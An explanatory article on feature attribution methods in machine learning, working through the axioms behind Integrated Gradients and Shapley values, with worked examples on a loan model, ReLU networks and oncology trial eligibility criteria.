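# Axioms and impossibility theorems for feature attribution

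## What a feature attribution is and why it was given axioms

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for explaining a single output of a model. Each method takes a model and one input and returns a number for each feature of the input, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. Developers use attributions to look for faults in a model. A retina specialist might use them to check whether a network that grades eye disease is relying on the lesions in a scan or on something else.

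The many feature attribution methods often return different numbers for the same model and input. Two of the best known, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, are well regarded in large part because they satisfy axioms, which are properties that their proponents say any good attribution must have. However, some theorems show that even when a method satisfies the axioms, users may be unable to work out from its attributions what the model would do if one of the features changed.

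### Model, input and baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines a model as a function f that turns a list of n features into a number, such as the probability of one class. An attribution at the input x, relative to a baseline input x′, is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to f(x). The definition leaves "contribution" undefined, and most of the later dispute is about what it should mean.

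The baseline is included because people who blame an outcome on a cause normally compare the outcome, at least tacitly, with a case where the cause is absent. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for a network that recognises objects. A lender might use a typical applicant.

Suppose the lender's model takes three features, income and debt (both in thousands of dollars) and a credit score, and computes a probability of approval:

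f = 0.05 + 0.005 × min(income, 60) + 0.0005 × credit score − 0.01 × debt

Income counts only up to 60. The model outputs 0.50 for an applicant with an income of 80, a credit score of 700 and a debt of 20, and 0.45 for the baseline applicant, with 40, 600 and 10. An attribution that accounts for the whole difference has 0.05 to distribute. Because each feature has its own term, the obvious split is +0.10 for income, +0.05 for the credit score and −0.10 for debt. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both return exactly these numbers. Real networks rarely separate into one term per feature, and where features interact there is more than one defensible way to divide the difference.

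### The simple methods

Several methods use no baseline and depend only on the model's behavior near x. The simplest is the gradient, the slope of the output in each feature at x, which gives the effect of a tiny change in that feature. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, credit Simonyan and colleagues (2013) with using it to draw saliency maps, which mark the pixels a classification is most sensitive to. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives a linear estimate of how much the feature adds to the output compared with setting it to zero.

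SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues proposed it in *SmoothGrad* (2017) after observing that an image classifier's gradients can fluctuate sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no gradients. It makes altered copies of the input by leaving out some of its parts, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even in that neighbourhood, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

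For the loan applicant, the gradient methods compare with the baseline attribution like this:

| Feature | Applicant | Baseline | Attribution against the baseline | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 40 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit score | 700 | 600 | +0.05 | +0.0005 | +0.35 |
| Debt | 20 | 10 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.20 |

The gradient of income is zero because the function is already flat at 80, which is called saturation. Gradient times input therefore also gives income zero. Its three attributions add up to 0.15, but setting all three features to zero would lower the output from 0.50 to 0.05, a drop of 0.45. The missing 0.30 is income's entire contribution. SmoothGrad recovers a little of it. With noise of standard deviation 20 on income, about one noisy copy in six falls below 60, so the average slope is about 0.0008 instead of zero. The amount recovered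 depends on how much noise the user adds.

### What a faithful attribution has to get right

The usual way to decide which column of that table is correct is to ask which explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and they distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could tell from the highlights when to trust the model, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output. They also argue that human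 judges cannot test for faithfulness, because judges who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

"Reasoning process" is hard to define, as Jacovi and Goldberg admit. A narrower and more workable standard is whether an attribution lets its user predict what the model would output if a feature changed. Such counterfactual questions have definite answers, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formalises two questions of this kind.

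One is recourse, or finding which way a person should move a feature to push the output in the direction they want. Formally, the question is whether the output is higher on average when feature j lies within δ above its present value than when it lies within δ below it, with every other feature fixed. The other is detecting spurious features, or checking whether the output depends on the feature at all within that range. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a hospital watermark on an X-ray, which should not affect the predicted probability of disease.

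Both questions need a stated range. The loan model does not depend on income if income can move by up to 10 in either direction, but it does if income can move by up to 30. Even with a fixed range, the attributions in the table can mislead in this simple model. If the lender approves at 0.55, the applicant can reach that threshold by paying off 5 of debt. The applicant might take income's +0.10, the largest positive number in the column, as a reason to earn more, but no raise would increase the model's output. And if the lender had picked a baseline applicant with a debt of 20, debt would have received an attribution of zero, even though each additional thousand borrowed would still lower the output by a percentage point.

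### The argument of 2017

Counterfactual questions are easy to check, but in 2017 researchers mostly evaluated attributions in other ways. Sundararajan and colleagues had good reasons to distrust those evaluations, so they turned to axioms.

One common test took the pixels with the highest attributions, varied their intensities at random and measured how far the model's score fell. A large fall was meant to show that the method had found the pixels that mattered. The trouble is that the altered images may look like nothing in the training data, so that the score may fall only because the network has never met such a thing. In the loan case the same test would produce applicants with no income and a superb credit score, of whom the lender has probably never seen one. Another test drew a box around the object in a photograph and computed what share of the attribution fell inside it. That penalises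 a method for reporting context even where the network relies on context. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which some of the attribution lands on the leaf, and nobody can tell from the box alone whether the method went wrong or the network really had used the leaf. (It is also a test of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, since a person drew the box.)

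They concluded that every empirical test they could think of confounded artefacts of perturbing the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. Smilkov and colleagues wrote in the same year that no ground truth existed for a quantitative evaluation, and compared methods by looking through 200 images.

Axioms avoid this difficulty because one can check them against the definition of a method, without data or a trained network. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Suppose the baseline is a loan applicant who earns 40, and the input is an otherwise identical applicant who earns 80. Their outputs are 0.40 and 0.50, but the gradient at the input gives income an attribution of zero. The gradient therefore violates the axiom, and anyone who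 accepts the axiom has to reject it as an attribution method. The framework came from economics, where the function gives the cost of a project and the aim is to divide that cost among the participants according to their demands.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method, leaving only those of the data and the network. This seems too strong, because an axiom excludes only the failure it describes, and a method may satisfy every axiom and still mislead in a way that none of them covers. The 2017 axioms mostly concern how to divide the difference in output between x and the baseline. None of them ties the sign or size of an attribution to the effect of changing a feature slightly from its current value, which is what both counterfactual questions ask about.

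Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so someone can always construct a case where it fails, and collecting such cases is not very informative. They would prefer to know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and regions of the input. Their caution applies to critics of the axioms as much as to defenders.

### Eligibility for cancer trials

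In medicine, people have already acted, or proposed to act, on a particular reading of these numbers. *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Liu et al., *Nature*, 2021) studied the rules that decide which patients may enter a cancer trial. James Zou, one of its authors, explained the motive in *A conversation with James Zou* (Siranosian, 2022): many patients want to join trials to get access to the most advanced treatments, and overly strict criteria keep them out.

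The team's software, Trial Pathfinder, uses health records to emulate completed trials in non-small-cell lung cancer under different sets of criteria. For each set S, it selects the patients who qualify and computes HR(S), the hazard ratio for survival, which is roughly the rate of death among treated patients divided by the rate among controls. A value below 1 favours the treatment. In attribution terms, HR is the model, each criterion is a feature that is either on or off, and the baseline is a trial with no criteria. The Shapley value of a criterion is the change in the hazard ratio from adding it to a set of other criteria, averaged with suitable weights over all such sets.

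Liu and colleagues interpreted criteria with Shapley values close to zero as ones that "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival", as quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues. Laboratory-test results were among the criteria that barely mattered, according to the overview *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, a study in the *Journal of Comparative Effectiveness Research*, applied the method to nine trials in multiple myeloma. It also took a value near zero to suggest no significant effect, and used this in a rule for dropping criteria. Its researchers recomputed the values on 1,000 resampled datasets per trial to get confidence intervals. This is a sensible guard against chance, but it doesn't show whether a Shapley value of zero, even if known precisely, means that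 a criterion has no significant effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues give the sentence from *Nature* as an example of an inference that their theorem undermines. However, they state the theorem for continuous features and extend it only to discrete features with more than a few values, so it does not cover a criterion that is either on or off. The inference also has a simpler weakness. Suppose a trial can use two criteria, A and B, and the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither, 0.75 with either one alone and 0.80 with both. Adding A lowers the ratio by 0.05 when B is absent and raises it by 0.05 when B is present, so A's Shapley value is zero, and so is B's. Yet a trial that uses both could lower its hazard ratio to 0.75 by dropping either one.

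Nothing suggests that the lung-cancer data looked like this. *Harnessing artificial intelligence* reports that relaxing the criteria together doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05, a direct measurement that does not depend on interpreting Shapley values. A later paper, *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, cites a simulation in the same disease that found little variation in hazard ratios across combinations of criteria. If the ratio hardly changes across combinations, there is little to cancel out, and "no effect" is probably a fair description. But the small spread is what justifies that description, and a Shapley value near zero does not reveal the spread.

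Researchers trust Shapley values with decisions of this sort in large part because the values satisfy the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for Integrated Gradients, or close relatives of those axioms. It is still unsettled whether satisfying the axioms justifies such a reading and, if it does so only sometimes, for which models and questions.

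## The axioms one by one

Sundararajan and colleagues called Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance fundamental axioms and found that most earlier methods violated at least one of them. They also used completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry to justify Integrated Gradients.

Many of the methods they rejected pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the features. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in *Not Just A Black Box*, passes back differences between each neuron's activation at the input and at the baseline. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides the output itself among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, and so on down, with several possible rules for the division. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation pass back a signal much like the gradient but drop its negative parts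 at each ReLU, the operation ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

The table follows the formal versions of the axioms in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022). In the table, f and g are models, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and aᵢ(f) is the attribution of feature i.

| Axiom | Formal statement | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If x and x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then aᵢ(f) ≠ 0 | Gradient |
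| Completeness | a₁(f) + … + aₙ(f) = f(x) − f(x′) | Gradient times input |
| Dummy, or Sensitivity(b) | If f does not vary with feature i anywhere, then aᵢ(f) = 0 | LRP with the z⁺ rule |
| Linearity | aᵢ(αf + βg) = α·aᵢ(f) + β·aᵢ(g) for all numbers α and β | Absolute value of gradient times input |
| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then aᵢ(f) = aⱼ(f) | Changing the features one at a time in a fixed order |
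| Implementation invariance | If two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions | DeepLIFT |

### Sensitivity(a)

Intuitively, a feature deserves some of the credit if changing it alone changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that gradients fail this test, using the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which saturates as income does in the loan model. It rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. They add that in practice this flaw makes gradient maps of photographs highlight irrelevant features.

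Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

Now suppose the user wants to know what would happen if x moved a little from 2. Any change smaller than 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient gives the right answer, and the attribution of 1 is wrong if the user takes it to mean that x matters here. For larger decreases the gradient is misleading, since lowering x to 0.5 would lower the output to 0.5. The example therefore counts against gradients only if the purpose of an attribution is to explain how the output got from its baseline value to its present one. Sundararajan and colleagues present Sensitivity(a) as something every attribution method should satisfy, but a user asking the local question has no reason to accept it.

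Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks fail in a way that is harder to excuse, because they can miss a feature's local effect as well as its effect relative to the baseline. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), moving from the baseline (3, 0) to the input (3, 1) changes only x₂ and lowers the output from 2 to 1. The gradient in x₂ at (3, 1) is −1. Because x₂ lowers the output, any signal that travels back to it is negative, and both methods set that signal to zero at ReLU(x₂). They therefore give x₂ an attribution of zero at every input.

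Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME offers no guarantee either, because the altered copies of the input it makes may all fall on a flat part of the function.

Sensitivity(a) is a weak requirement. An attribution of −0.001 for a feature that raised the output by 1 would satisfy it. The axiom also applies only to an input and baseline that differ in a single feature, and a photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom even if the axiom places no constraint on the explanation a user sees.

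### Completeness

Completeness applies to every pair of input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as a check that the accounting is comprehensive, and say it matters most when people use the model's score as a number, such as an insurance premium computed from credit features. They used it with a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, reporting that, for one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages make sense only because completeness holds and the score at the baseline was close to zero, so the attributions add up to roughly the score. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue that, because of completeness, the size of an attribution is the amount the feature contributed to the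 change in output, and its sign is the direction of that contribution.

Gradient times input violates the axiom, as it did for the loan applicant. For the two-feature network above, its attributions at (3, 1) are 3 and −1, which sum to 2, but the output there is only 1 higher than at (0, 0).

With one feature, completeness determines the attribution. Any complete method must return 1 for the saturating function, so all of them, not just Integrated Gradients, give the wrong answer to the local question. The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for the lender. With a baseline of 1, every complete method would return 0. With several features, completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among them. For example, a method that always gave the whole difference to the first feature in the list would be complete.

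Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies Sensitivity(a), reasoning that if only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, the whole difference in output must go to it. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that this argument is incomplete because it assumes that the unchanged features get zero. Integrated Gradients does give them zero, since it multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. So does any other path method whose path is monotone, meaning that each feature moves in only one direction from the baseline to the input. A feature with the same value at both ends of such a path cannot move, so it gets zero.

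A path that doubles back can break the implication. Lundstrom and colleagues consider the path that starts at (0, 0), goes to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and ends at (1, 0). Apply it to f = x₁(1 − x₂), which is 0 at the start and 1 at the end:

1. x₂ rises from 0 to 1 while x₁ is 0. The output stays at 0.
2. x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ is 1. The output stays at 0.
3. x₂ falls from 1 to 0 while x₁ is 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, and x₂ gets the credit.

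The attributions are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. They add up to the right total, but x₁ is the only feature that differs between the two endpoints. The method also satisfies dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, so the implication still fails when those axioms are added.

Few people would choose such a path, and Lundstrom and colleagues assume that the 2017 paper meant monotone paths, but the axioms alone do not exclude it. On f = x₁x₂, the same path gives x₂ an attribution of −1, although raising either feature never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such results by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. They needed it to repair the claim that only path methods satisfy the axioms.

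### Dummy

A feature that the model ignores should get no credit. Gradient-based methods meet this requirement easily because the gradient with respect to such a feature is zero everywhere, but some propagation rules do not. LRP's z⁺ rule divides a neuron's score only among the neurons that push it up. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies this rule to an image classifier in which some regions of the image have no connection to the output. The paper then adds a layer with two extra neurons that sum the activity in those regions, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the classifier computes the same function as before. The z⁺ rule disregards the negative neuron and sends most of the attribution to regions that cannot affect the output.

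The same thing happens in a small network with three hidden neurons, h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = x₂, and output h₁ + h₂ − h₃, which equals x₁. At (1, 3) the output is 1. The z⁺ rule divides this between h₁ and h₂ in the ratio 1 to 3, so x₁ gets 0.25 and x₂ gets 0.75.

The dummy axiom covers only features that never affect the model's output. Income affects the loan model's output below 60, so the axiom does not constrain income's attribution for an applicant who earns 80. The converse of the axiom is false, because a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect the output, like the two trial criteria whose effects cancelled in their Shapley values.

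### Linearity

If a lender averages the outputs of two models, linearity requires the attributions for the combined model to be the average of the attributions for each. Doubling a model's output must also double its attributions. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) defines gradient times input with an absolute value around the product, which breaks the axiom. For f = x₁ at x₁ = 2, x₁ gets an attribution of 2 under both f and −f, so linearity requires an attribution of 4 under their sum. But the sum is zero everywhere, so x₁ gets 0.

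Linearity and dummy together determine which parts of an additive model can affect a feature's attribution. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), as the loan model is, the attribution of feature i depends only on fᵢ. By linearity, it is the sum of what feature i gets in each function, and by dummy, feature i gets zero in every function except fᵢ. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if it has the weaker property that feature i's attribution in such a model depends only on fᵢ. If the method is also complete, the attribution must equal fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), so any method that satisfies linearity, dummy and completeness must return +0.10, +0.05 and −0.10 for the loan applicant.

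Lundstrom and colleagues prove a related result for models that don't separate in this way. Suppose that f and g have the same slope in feature i at every point. Then f − g does not depend on feature i, so the dummy axiom gives that feature zero attribution in f − g, and by linearity its attributions in f and g are equal. The attribution of a feature can therefore depend only on the input, the baseline and the model's slope in that feature. It may depend on that slope anywhere in the domain, and the slope at the input needn't carry any special weight. In the saturating example, the input is at 2, but the whole attribution of 1 comes from the slope between 0 and 1.

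Linearity applies only to weighted sums. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and then turn the scores into probabilities with a non-linear function. Attributions for the score of "dog" do not determine the attributions for its probability, so a developer has to decide which to explain.

### Symmetry

In the logistic model sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ + …), swapping x₁ and x₂ doesn't change the output. If both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, it would be odd to give one more credit than the other.

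A method that changes the features one at a time in a fixed order gives unequal credit to interchangeable features in some models. For f = x₁x₂, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input, raising x₁ first changes nothing, because x₂ is still 0. Raising x₂ then takes the output from 0 to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. Integrated Gradients moves both features together and gives each ½, and Shapley values give the same result by averaging over the two orders.

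Symmetry seldom applies to a trained network, because two features are hardly ever exactly interchangeable. For example, a model that adds income to savings is symmetric if both are in dollars, but not if income is in thousands of dollars. Lundstrom and colleagues discuss a separate axiom for units, affine scale invariance. It requires a feature's attribution to stay the same when the feature is rescaled or shifted, as in a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. Even in a symmetric model, symmetry doesn't constrain the attributions for an input where the two features have different values, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3.

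### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues base this axiom on the everyday meaning of attribution, which is assigning credit for the output to the input features, regardless of how the network is built. They also note that a network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with two different sets of parameter values, and training may reach either set depending on where it started. It would be undesirable for the attributions to depend on which set it reached.

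Their counterexample consists of the two-feature network from above and a close relative:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The first subtracts 1 after applying ReLU to x₁, and the second subtracts it before. This makes a difference to the inner sum only when x₁ is below 1, and in that case neither inner sum is above zero, so both networks output 0. They compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the methods give these attributions to x₁ and x₂:

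| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's change by its average slope along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The output is zero over the first half of the line, and the slopes over the second half are +1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂. The average slopes are therefore 0.5 and −0.5, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, and this calculation uses only the function.

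DeepLIFT also uses the inner sum. In f, the sum rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input while the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT multiplies each variable's contribution to the sum by ½. The contributions of x₁ and x₂ are 3 and −1, so their attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the attributions equal the contributions, 2 and −1.

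Ordinary gradients avoid this problem because, by the chain rule, the slope of a composite function is the product of the slopes of its steps, however the function is divided into steps. For x₁ at (3, 1), the product is 1 in both networks. DeepLIFT instead multiplies ratios of differences, called discrete gradients. For x₁, the product is 1 × ½ = ½ in f and ⅔ × 1 = ⅔ in g.

Sundararajan and colleagues express the failure of the chain rule as an inequality between one ratio of differences and the product of two. This is incorrect for single numbers, because the intermediate difference cancels and the two sides are equal. The rule fails when several features combine before a non-linear step, as x₁ and x₂ do here. The ratio for that step then depends on everything that enters the sum and on where the network subtracts its constant.

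The LRP row depends on how the rule treats the constant −1. Dividing the output in proportion to the contributions of x₁ and x₂, and giving the constant no share, reproduces the values in the table. If the constant takes a share, LRP returns (3, −1) for both networks, the same as gradient times input. In ReLU networks, the simplest form of LRP always reduces to gradient times input. That form is implementation invariant but, like the gradient, it fails Sensitivity(a) and completeness. So most of the LRP rules people use break implementation invariance, but not all of them do.

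Lundstrom and Razaviyayn count SmoothGrad and SHAP among the invariant methods, and LIME is invariant too because it uses only the model's outputs. Sources disagree about guided backpropagation. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper on Integrated Gradients, lists it as breaking the axiom, while *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) lists it as satisfying the axiom. The 2016 paper seems to be right. Pixel intensities are never negative, so adding a ReLU directly after a pixel doesn't change the function. But guided backpropagation drops negative signals at that ReLU that would otherwise reach the pixel.

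### The price of invariance and the case for propagation rules

An invariant method returns the same attributions for every network that computes a given function, so its attributions contain no information about how a particular network computes it. If x₂ detects a hospital watermark in the earlier three-neuron network, whose output is x₁ + x₂ − x₂, an invariant method that satisfies dummy gives the watermark zero attribution. This is correct for predicting the network's outputs. But if an engineer removed h₃ to shrink the network, the output would become x₁ + x₂, and the engineer could not have learned from the attributions that the original network was carrying the watermark internally.

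*Pruning by Explaining* (2019) uses LRP relevance scores to decide which parts of a network to remove. It acknowledges that LRP is not implementation invariant. It prefers a rule that follows only positive contributions because that rule identifies the pathways that support the output.

Defenders of LRP mostly accept that it violates implementation invariance but dispute how much this matters. Pahde and colleagues agree that invariance is desirable if one thinks of the network as a function. But they argue that propagation rules explain a prediction as messages passing between neurons, so the explanation depends on the network's structure by design. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) develops this view by factorising the relevance of a chain of neurons like the probability of a path through a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the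 one before. An algorithm can then compute the relevance of any chosen set of internal neurons. Only a method sensitive to implementation can do this, because a function has no internal neurons.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also argues for LRP on practical grounds, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network and avoids gradient shattering, the erratic fluctuation of gradients in deep networks. *AttnLRP* (2024) adds that researchers can write new rules for new kinds of layer, and reports that gradient times input is noisy and scores poorly on faithfulness.

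The structural defence works well for questions about neurons but less well for attributions to input features, because much of the structure that affects LRP interests no one. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations to stabilise training, becomes a fixed scaling and shift after training. Merging it into a neighbouring linear layer leaves every output unchanged but may change LRP's attributions. Pahde and colleagues recommend merging such layers before applying LRP, a step they call canonization. It was generally beneficial across the image classifiers and the question-answering network they tested, though the effect depended on which aspect of quality they measured. In practice, this restores invariance for the differences that people have noticed. It wouldn't help with f and g, which contain no batch normalisation and no adjacent linear layers to merge.

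*When Explanations Lie* (2019) raises a more serious objection. It replaces learned weights with random ones and checks whether the attribution map changes. LRP, guided backpropagation and the other modified propagation methods in the study all failed this check, except DeepLIFT. A map that stays almost the same after part of the network is randomized can hardly describe how that network computes its output, which was supposed to be the advantage of giving up invariance. The result does not settle the matter for later rules, such as those in *AttnLRP*. DeepLIFT passes the check even though it breaks invariance, so depending on the implementation is a different fault from being insensitive to the weights.

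One can also keep the invariant total and report the internal structure separately. Lundstrom and colleagues build on a method that splits each feature's Integrated Gradients attribution into the portions that flow through each neuron of a layer. The chain rule guarantees that the portions add up to the original attribution. In the watermark network at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, x₂ receives +3 through h₂ and −3 through h₃. The total is zero, as the dummy axiom requires, and the engineer can see from the two portions that removing either neuron would make the output depend on the watermark.

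## Integrated Gradients and its uniqueness claims

Integrated Gradients satisfies all six of these axioms for most models, but so do other methods. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that the axioms allow only methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and that symmetry then rules out every path except the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses. Neither claim is true as stated, but later papers proved corrected versions that require more axioms.

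### The formula and the proof of completeness

A path method starts from a path γ(t) that is at the baseline x′ when t = 0 and at the input x when t = 1. The attribution of feature i is

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

At each point, the integrand is the slope of the output in feature i multiplied by the speed at which feature i is moving. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Feature i then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

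aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As t increases, the output changes at the rate

d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives a₁ + … + aₙ. This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals. The proof does not require a straight path, so completeness is no reason to prefer Integrated Gradients to any other path method.

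For f = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the partial derivatives are x₂² in x₁ and 2x₁x₂ in x₂. Both features equal t along the straight line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients assigns ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 to x₁ and ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3 to x₂.

For a neural network, a developer replaces the integral with a sum: divide the line into m equal steps, compute the gradient at the end of each step, average the gradients and multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), and increasing m if they do not. For x₁x₂², 20 steps give 0.359 and 0.718, which add up to 1.076 instead of 1, so a developer who wanted 5% accuracy would need more.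 Fifty steps bring the total to 1.030. (Computing each gradient in the middle of its step is more accurate, and gives 0.999 with only 20.)

The check can miss errors that cancel between features. For f = x₁² − x₂² and the same two points, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, which are twice the exact values but still add up to the correct total of zero.

### Models with kinks

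The 2017 paper stated completeness for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these conditions are not enough. Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at almost every point. Integrated Gradients would add up those zeros and return 0, even though the output rose by 1.

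No ReLU network computes Cantor's staircase, so this counterexample matters mainly for the proof. Their other example, max(x₁, x₂), is closer to practice because it appears in any network with max pooling. It has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of such points, so the attributions along it are undefined. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, provided the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path.

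Software still returns attributions for max(x₁, x₂), but they can depend on how a programmer wrote the function. The function equals both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. If the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, as is usual, Integrated Gradients returns (0, 1) for the first version and (1, 0) for the second. The method therefore violates implementation invariance at this input, although that property was supposed to be one of its main advantages.

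Smoothing the network can avoid this problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that approximates it. They proved that as the approximation improves, the attributions approach those of the original network wherever the straight-line path almost never touches a kink. Their theorem does not cover the tie in max(x₁, x₂), but both smoothed versions give each feature ½ there, so they at least agree.

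### Other paths give other answers

Suppose a path raises the features of f = x₁x₂² from 0 one at a time. If x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ rises, so the method attributes the whole increase to x₂. If x₂ rises first, the method attributes the whole increase to x₁.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
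| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two one-at-a-time paths (Shapley values) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every row adds up to 1. The output is zero unless both features are above zero, so the increase is a joint effect, and completeness does not determine how to divide it between them.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged Shapley values as a competing method. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in f to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute ½ to each feature. They wrote that preferring either result seemed somewhat subjective.

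There were practical reasons for avoiding Shapley values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in 10,000! orders, and evaluating even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Changing features one at a time also creates mixtures of the input and the baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data.

### The two steps of the 2017 argument

The claim that the axioms lead to path methods came from Friedman (2004), who studied how to divide a project's cost among participants according to their demands, a problem in economics. He proved that any method of dividing the cost that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy is either a path method with a monotone path or an average of several. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the result to neural networks, arguing that attribution is the same mathematical problem with the baseline fixed at zero.

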